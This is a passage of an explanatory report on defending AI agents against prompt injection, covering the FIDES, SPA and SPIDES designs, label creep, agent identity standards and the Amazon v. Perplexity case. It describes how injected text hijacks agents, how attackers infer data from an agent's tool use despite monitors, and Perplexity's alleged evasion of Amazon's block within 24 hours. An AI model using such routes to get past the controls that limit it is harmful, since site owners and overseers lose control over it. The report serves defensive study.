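FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model behind placeholders. When the plan depends on the text, as when Ruth wants a calendar entry only if an email contains a meeting request, FIDES can have an isolated model answer only "yes" or "no". An attacker may be able to falsify the answer but cannot fit instructions into one bit.

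The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated workplaces, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without protection, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, but none succeeded with policy checks. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there were no attacks.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
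| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some tasks were lost because GPT-4o often confused the placeholders. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Others fail by design, including many banking tasks that tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which looks the same as prompt injection if the file is untrusted.

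Tracking information flow can reduce an agent's usefulness more than it improves security. In *SPA* (2026), a newer design, the agent writes its plan before reading any data, and that alone kept the attack success rate to at most 0.4%. Adding information-flow control stopped the last four successful attacks but cut completed tasks from 53% to 29%, mostly because it rejected plans that passed untrusted results to more sensitive tools.

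*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported better results in browsers, with newer models. They argue that restoring the same-origin policy for agents is neither sufficient nor necessary, because private data can leak within one site and many legitimate tasks cross sites. SPIDES instead labels the separate parts of a page. On a shop's page, the agent sees the price, which the shop wrote, but gets placeholders for a customer's review and the user's saved card number. If the agent asks to see the review, SPIDES treats everything the agent does afterwards as possibly influenced by the reviewer, and the user must approve its clicks on sites where she may have an account.

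Zverev and colleagues built 28 linked websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. As a worst case, they let the attacker choose a model's output whenever the model had seen hostile text. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of the ordinary tasks. For three of the five models, SOPGuard or an unprotected agent had the highest completion rate.

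Those completion rates assume an ideal user who always recognises an unsafe request. Real people do much worse, especially once approving becomes a habit. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task and SOPGuard for 0.22.

### Do the old objections to tainting still hold?

These designs bring back the idea behind data tainting, which Netscape turned off by default and then dropped, partly because it produced so many warnings. Researchers kept returning to the idea. For example, Bloomgarden (2012), in *A Data Flow Tracker and Reference Monitor for WebKit and JavaScriptCore*, added labels to the engine behind Apple's Safari browser. He let website developers write the rules because he expected users to ignore pop-ups. The major browsers stayed with the same-origin policy.

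The taint that stayed on a script until its page closed is an example of what researchers call label creep, and the problem is worse for agents. It is hard to tell which of the words a language model read affected its answer, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. If Ruth's assistant reads one confidential email in the morning, everything it writes that day may count as confidential.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in groups of agents that pass data to each other, without using real models. Dividing the work among more agents reduced label creep, and so did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But more agents can mean many more connections to monitor, and no arrangement prevented the spread completely. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a safe way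 to remove labels.

Data can also still leak without being copied, as when a script finds a PIN by guessing. Netscape tried to catch such leaks, but FIDES doesn't. An attacker who can see which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may be able to infer something about the data. According to the FIDES paper, blocking this would rule out almost any outside action after the agent had read something secret. *ES4 Security* (Mascaro, 2008), a discussion of JavaScript's future, quotes a similar warning about control flow, along with a remark about "the folly of putting the user in the loop".

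The case against tainting is weaker for agents, partly because an agent starts with a request from the user. Navigator could detect that a script was trying to send data, but not whether the user wanted it sent. If no untrusted text has influenced the agent, SPIDES treats sending private data to another site as part of the user's request and may allow it without a prompt.

The simpler alternative, the same-origin policy, has also become less attractive. In the 1990s few pages needed to combine private data from several sites, but people use agents largely for that purpose. In the SPIDES tests, 22 of the 56 ordinary tasks required data to cross origins, so a strict ban on such transfers would have made them impossible.

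The new designs could still fail in deployment. SPIDES depends on website owners to label the parts of their pages, and on a site the user trusts, it treats anything without a label as trustworthy and public. If a trusted shop hasn't labeled its pages, SPIDES would treat customer reviews as the shop's own words. CORS has the opposite, safer default. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide, but most sites' weak Content Security Policies suggest that owners won't label carefully without pressure.

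### Whether vendors share a boundary

Browser makers haven't settled on a common boundary for agents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that rules varied widely across the seven products they tested, including whether an agent could read embedded pages from other origins. Agent Origin Sets is Google's own design. OpenAI adopted several of Brave's security recommendations in Atlas, according to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page on Sahib's website, but those recommendations aren't a common rule that websites can rely on.

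Coding agents come closest to this separation, because Anthropic and OpenAI both use the operating system to confine commands. But the permitted folders and servers vary by product and user, so two sandboxed agents may have quite different powers. The Rule of Two has also spread beyond Meta, but only as advice that developers are free to ignore. McKerchar recommends it to customers of the security company Sophos in *Inside the lethal trifecta*.

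Researchers at Google and Microsoft have converged on separating the model that plans from the model that reads. Chrome's User Alignment Critic draws partly on CaMeL. Chrome, SOPGuard and SPIDES all use the web's existing definition of an origin, though they have different rules about what may cross between origins. Chaikin and Sahib have called for vendors to standardise the boundaries where appropriate. For now, a website owner who wanted to help would have to prepare an agent sitemap for ceLLMate and separate labels for SPIDES, without knowing whether any popular browser would read either.

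## How might agent permissions consolidate, and what would speed it up?

Agent permissions will probably be standardized one part at a time. Identity and account access, meaning how an agent proves what it is and gets into an account, should come first, because MCP and most of the newer proposals already rely on OAuth for account access. Standards for approving single actions, such as one payment, look harder to agree on. Isolation, which limits what an agent can reach and where it can send data, looks hardest, and browser makers haven't agreed on a boundary for agents.

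The probabilities below are inferences from the history of web conventions, not results from a survey or model. They use the same test for what counts as a standard as the older cases. Enforcement came three years after first deployment for OAuth 1.0, four years for SameSite cookies and more than twenty years for HTTPS. MCP will be four years old in November 2028.

| Layer | Likeliest outcome by the end of 2028 | Rival outcome | Observation that would change the estimate |
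|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and account access | Most large services that offer agents a direct connection accept only OAuth tokens (75%) | Agents with their own identities and signed requests displace OAuth (10%) | A provider of Google's size admits agents to personal accounts without OAuth |
| Approval of single actions | Each vendor keeps its own prompts and automatic checks (65%) | Services demand proof that the user approved one particular action, starting with payments (25%) | A card network or large bank refuses agents' payments without such proof |
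| Isolation | Vendors keep different boundaries (75%) | The main browser makers enforce nearly the same rule on moving data between sites (20%) | A second large browser maker copies Chrome's origin sets |

### Account access

OAuth is the most likely to become the standard because providers already run it, and US government advice also builds on it. The NCCoE's February 2026 paper proposes building example systems from commercial products and publishing a guide to them. It lists MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, a framework that gives programs cryptographic identities, among the standards to use. In August NIST wrote that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system operating them, but that existing ways of delegating access suit many uses. It followed this in October with another post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

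The NCCoE project covers only agents inside organisations, where managers can see and control more. It leaves agents that serve individuals, such as Ruth's travel assistant, and outside agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, a software vendor's commentary on the August post, explains that consumer services are harder because a company often can't tell a customer from an agent that has her password. The 75% therefore applies only to services that offer agents a direct connection. Many agents may keep using ordinary web pages with the user's login.

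It also measures adoption, not safety. If services also had to reject tokens issued for a different server, the estimate would fall to about 45%. MCP already requires that check, but Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in every OAuth server they tested.

The rival path starts from the agent instead of the user's account. Spruce Systems (2026), a company that makes identity software, told NIST that setting up a new OAuth connection with a person involved for each interaction creates unnecessary overhead. Spruce would instead give each agent an identity and a set of capabilities, which software grants for specific purposes that people can understand. This is close to Hardt's AAuth and resembles Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. Like GNAP, it faces the obstacle that large providers would have to run a second system to get benefits they can mostly add to their existing one. It is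 most likely to start with new services that don't have an OAuth system.

### Approvals and isolation

MCP standardises how a server asks for confirmation but leaves companies to decide which actions need one. Vendors have a commercial reason to interrupt users rarely, and each uses different software to judge risk. The NCCoE paper still had open questions about how an agent might convey the intent of its actions and how to tie a person's approval to a particular agent. Captain Compliance mentions vendors that model approvals on flight plans, and Haidar points to Phil Windley's idea of "authorized trajectories", which covers an agent's whole intended path. Both approaches share a problem with AAuth's missions, because something must judge whether each step belongs to the plan.

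Payments are the most promising exception. A payment has an amount and a recipient, which ordinary software can compare exactly with what the user approved. Visa and Mastercard can also require merchants to adopt a standard, as they did with HTTPS when few other sites used it. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops ways to sign in without passwords, is working on authenticators that tie an agent to its user, though Captain Compliance describes that work as early. A rule for payments wouldn't cover other harmful actions, such as an agent sending an embarrassing email.

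The 1990s give some reason to expect vendors to converge on isolation rules. Microsoft adopted a version of Netscape's same-origin policy without a written standard, and agents from different vendors, like browsers then, read the same pages and face the same attackers. But the same-origin policy blocked little that most users wanted, whereas agents completed many fewer tasks when FIDES and SPA enforced their limits. A vendor with a looser rule can therefore sell a more capable agent, at least until attackers steal from its customers.

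Coding agents will probably converge sooner, because sandboxes use limits that operating systems already provide and don't require websites to cooperate. There is perhaps a 60% chance that most leading coding agents will sandbox commands by default at the end of 2028, though the folders and servers they allow will still differ.

Published forecasts are less specific than these. Haidar expects the identity field to solve the technical problem as it always has, "well, and just in time". But Haidar's own history suggests that the solution will come eventually, after a good deal of theft. MIT introduced passwords on a shared computer in 1961, and within a year a student had printed the password file. OAuth arrived after Twitter's users had given their passwords to many applications, and the repairs to OAuth 2.0 took over a decade.

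The white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* is closer to the estimates in the table. It lists resources for securing today's agents but treats delegated authority and access control for highly autonomous agents as unsolved. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) reports less duplication between the two bodies' AI work than readers might expect. That modestly favours consolidation, since rival groups writing the same standard would be evidence against it.

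### Where the comparison with the web breaks down

A developer of a calendar application can list the scopes it needs before releasing it. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* contrasts agents, which plan as they go, with traditional software, which executes fixed instructions. The NCCoE paper asks how anyone can establish "least privilege", the smallest set of rights a job requires, when nobody can fully predict the job's actions. The history is therefore a poor guide to approvals but a better one to account access, because a server checks a token the same way regardless of why the agent sent it.

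Control is also more concentrated. Netscape controlled a browser, but other people wrote the pages. Google makes both Gemini and Chrome, OpenAI makes its models and the Atlas browser, and Anthropic makes Claude and Claude Code, so one company can supply both the program that decides what to do and the program that limits it. Anthropic could make automatic checking the default in Claude Code without asking any website. But when a company tightens the limits, its agent can complete fewer tasks, and a regulator may suspect that the limits favour the company's own services, as the CMA did with Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome.

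Agent permission rules are also changing faster than OAuth's did. MCP's maintainers revised its authorization rules four times in sixteen months, while the IETF took nearly eight years to finish its security advice for OAuth 2.0. Frequent revisions let a good fix spread quickly, but developers may ignore a rule they expect to change again.

### When the platform objects

OAuth requires permission from both the user and the platform. Ruth decides whether her assistant may read her calendar, and the calendar provider decides whether to offer that access. An agent in her browser needs only her login. Amazon's suit against Perplexity tests whether the user's permission is enough when the platform refuses.

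The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string, a label in each request that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon's complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity stop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*), and Amazon sued in November.

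Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar California law. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. She ordered Perplexity to stay out of password-protected areas. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused her order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

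Mozilla, which makes Firefox, joined the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) supporting Perplexity. Like an AI agent, a browser is a tool that one company supplies and a user directs, which may explain Mozilla's interest. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested picturing a user who gives Perplexity a key, and said "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", according to a report on Stockopedia.

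On 4 August the court lifted the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The browser on the user's own machine contacts Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers never do, so the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon, with the assistant's help. The assistant can't be the intruder because the law concerns people, and software is a tool however advanced it is. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose users to criminal charges.

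The judges limited the decision to the meaning of "access" in these laws and to the way Comet worked with Amazon. In a footnote, reproduced in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

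Amazon then turned to contracts. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, with a notice that an unauthorized agent violated terms Amazon's customers had accepted. The next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that also relies on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' credentials. Meta says the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. In late September 2026 the Perplexity suit was back in the district court, and the contract claims were undecided.

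So far, the user's permission has protected Perplexity from an anti-hacking claim but hasn't required Amazon to let agents in. Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That comparison fits a service that resells meals better than a tool that presses buttons the customer could press herself, although Amazon has a real interest in knowing whether a program has the customer's password.

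The decision also encourages a design nearly opposite to the one NIST recommends. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents use. That favours an agent that acts through the user's full login in her browser over one with its own narrow credential.

Identification has a similar problem. An IETF group called Web Bot Auth is developing a way for automated visitors to prove cryptographically who they are, according to Flanagan. But an agent that identifies itself is easier to block, so honest vendors may lose access that dishonest ones keep. P3P put honest websites at the same disadvantage. Web Bot Auth needs either services that admit identified agents or a penalty for agents that hide their identity.

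Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, comments under McCarthy's post that if every website sets contract terms for agents, people may break them without knowing. He also sees why the law might respect a site owner's clear refusal, and doubts there are easy answers. If courts enforce such terms, large services could push agents towards OAuth or keep out their competitors' agents.

### Levers with a strong record

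Refusing to accept old methods has the best record of speeding adoption. Twitter ended password access about nine months after announcing the change, and Gmail's rules led millions of domains to publish authentication records. For agents, account providers could stop accepting permanent keys, and leading AI applications could refuse MCP servers that fail basic checks.

Refusing a method of access works best when there is a usable replacement. Developers of Twitter applications could switch to OAuth and keep their applications. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, which leaves Muse's users nothing to switch to. Without a replacement, companies are likely to work around the refusal, as Perplexity allegedly did within 24 hours.

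Safe defaults would speed consolidation almost as much, and they need less cooperation. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* cites Anthropic's list of products that have adopted MCP, which includes ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code. If those five turned on a check by default, it would affect a large share of users. Safe defaults may also work for servers, since by Dreyer's figure three frameworks are behind 73% of them. Smithery's hosted servers show that developers will accept sign-in when somebody else sets it up.

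The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) strengthens the case for defaults. It describes gaps that companies must close before they use MCP where security is critical. TechInformed's summary lists weak access controls, poor approval workflows, inadequate management of tokens over their lifetime, and limited audit logs. The summary also quotes MCP's specification, which states that the protocol can't enforce consent. Applications and servers therefore have to enforce it. The July revision of MCP tightened the rules for tokens, but those rules can't fix bad approval prompts or missing logs.

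### Levers that need help

Conformance tests rarely change behaviour on their own, and they can leave out important protections. The OpenID Foundation's older tests omitted the best-known OAuth protections for years, and its December tests of MCP products don't check resistance to attack. Tests have much more effect when someone acts on the results. For example, an AI application could refuse to connect to servers that fail, as Google refused to show consent screens for unreviewed applications in 2017.

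Procurement rules have little record of success in spreading standards. US rules for federal agencies didn't keep P3P from failing, and plans for similar rules on DNSSEC didn't persuade many .com owners to sign their domains. In Ozment and Schechter's model, a mandate on a minority helps only if it pushes adoption past the tipping point.

Large employers may have more influence than governments, because agent makers want their contracts. A company could refuse to buy any agent that doesn't support ID-JAG or keep logs. Such contracts could take their wording from the eventual NCCoE guide or, for defence suppliers, from the NSA's list. They would mostly help people at work.

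The evidence on liability is mixed. California's enforcement made Global Privacy Control matter to websites that had ignored Do Not Track, so a legal duty can make companies honor a signal they would rather ignore. It worked because the law specified exactly how companies must treat the signal. *Amazon v. Perplexity* provides no such instructions for developers. The court also treated the user as the one who enters the site, which reduces some of the legal pressure on developers, though it left tort claims open. Goldman expects future cases to depend on exactly what each provider's software does and to be expensive to litigate. A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by creating a legal presumption that a vendor took reasonable care if it followed a named standard. That would give vendors a reason to adopt the standard, but it would also make a poor standard harder to replace.

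Royalty-free licences remove one obstacle to adoption but do little else to encourage it. The open agreement covering OAuth's early specifications and Anthropic's transfer of MCP to the Linux Foundation probably reassured competitors. But free DNSSEC software has existed for years, and a lack of it was never the reason domain owners didn't sign their domains.

### Incidents and disclosure

Frightening incidents have sped up adoption mainly when a remedy was nearly ready, as Site Isolation was when researchers published Spectre. Agents have no comparable remedy for prompt injection yet. After Brave disclosed the flaw in Comet, Perplexity patched it, but the industry didn't settle on a common boundary. Another such flaw would probably lead to more patches to individual products, unless browser makers had already built and tested a shared rule.

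A remedy also has to be turned on to work. Requiring ordinary sign-in would have been enough to protect the customer database that Zhou and colleagues found open to the internet in 2026, and a safe default would have required it.

Disclosure helps other vendors as well as the one that made the mistake. If a company explains how an agent got past a limit, others can test their own products for the same fault, much as OAuth providers worked together in 2009 on a flaw they shared. A long delay wastes most of that benefit. A shared deadline for reporting faults in enough technical detail to reproduce them would cause vendors some embarrassment, but it would probably help more than another voluntary statement of principles.

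### The danger of settling too early

MCP's maintainers have already had to undo early choices, including dynamic registration, which they recommended in March 2025 and deprecated sixteen months later. If a large provider had required dynamic registration in 2025, it would have locked in the method's faults.

Haidar draws a warning from earlier identity systems. X.500, a plan for a single worldwide directory of identities, failed because it was too complex, and LDAP, a simpler way to look up directory entries, replaced it. Microsoft's Passport failed to become the login for the whole web because no one would give a single company that much control. Agent makers could repeat both mistakes by creating an elaborate language for describing purposes or by relying on one vendor's registry of approved agents.

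Delay also causes problems. Developers get used to whatever works and keep using it after the original reasons for it are gone. Many pages still used Netscape's `document.domain` two decades later, and applications used OAuth's implicit flow long after experts had turned against it.

The risk depends on who would have to change later. A browser maker can replace its rule for confining agents in an update, much as Google added Site Isolation, so it can safely enforce an imperfect rule now. Labels that millions of websites write into their pages are far harder to withdraw. Services can safely require tokens to work only at the server they were issued for, since that rule has a clear purpose and nobody has proposed a reason to drop it. A standard vocabulary for an agent's tasks should wait until someone has measured whether it stops more misuse than a well-chosen scope.
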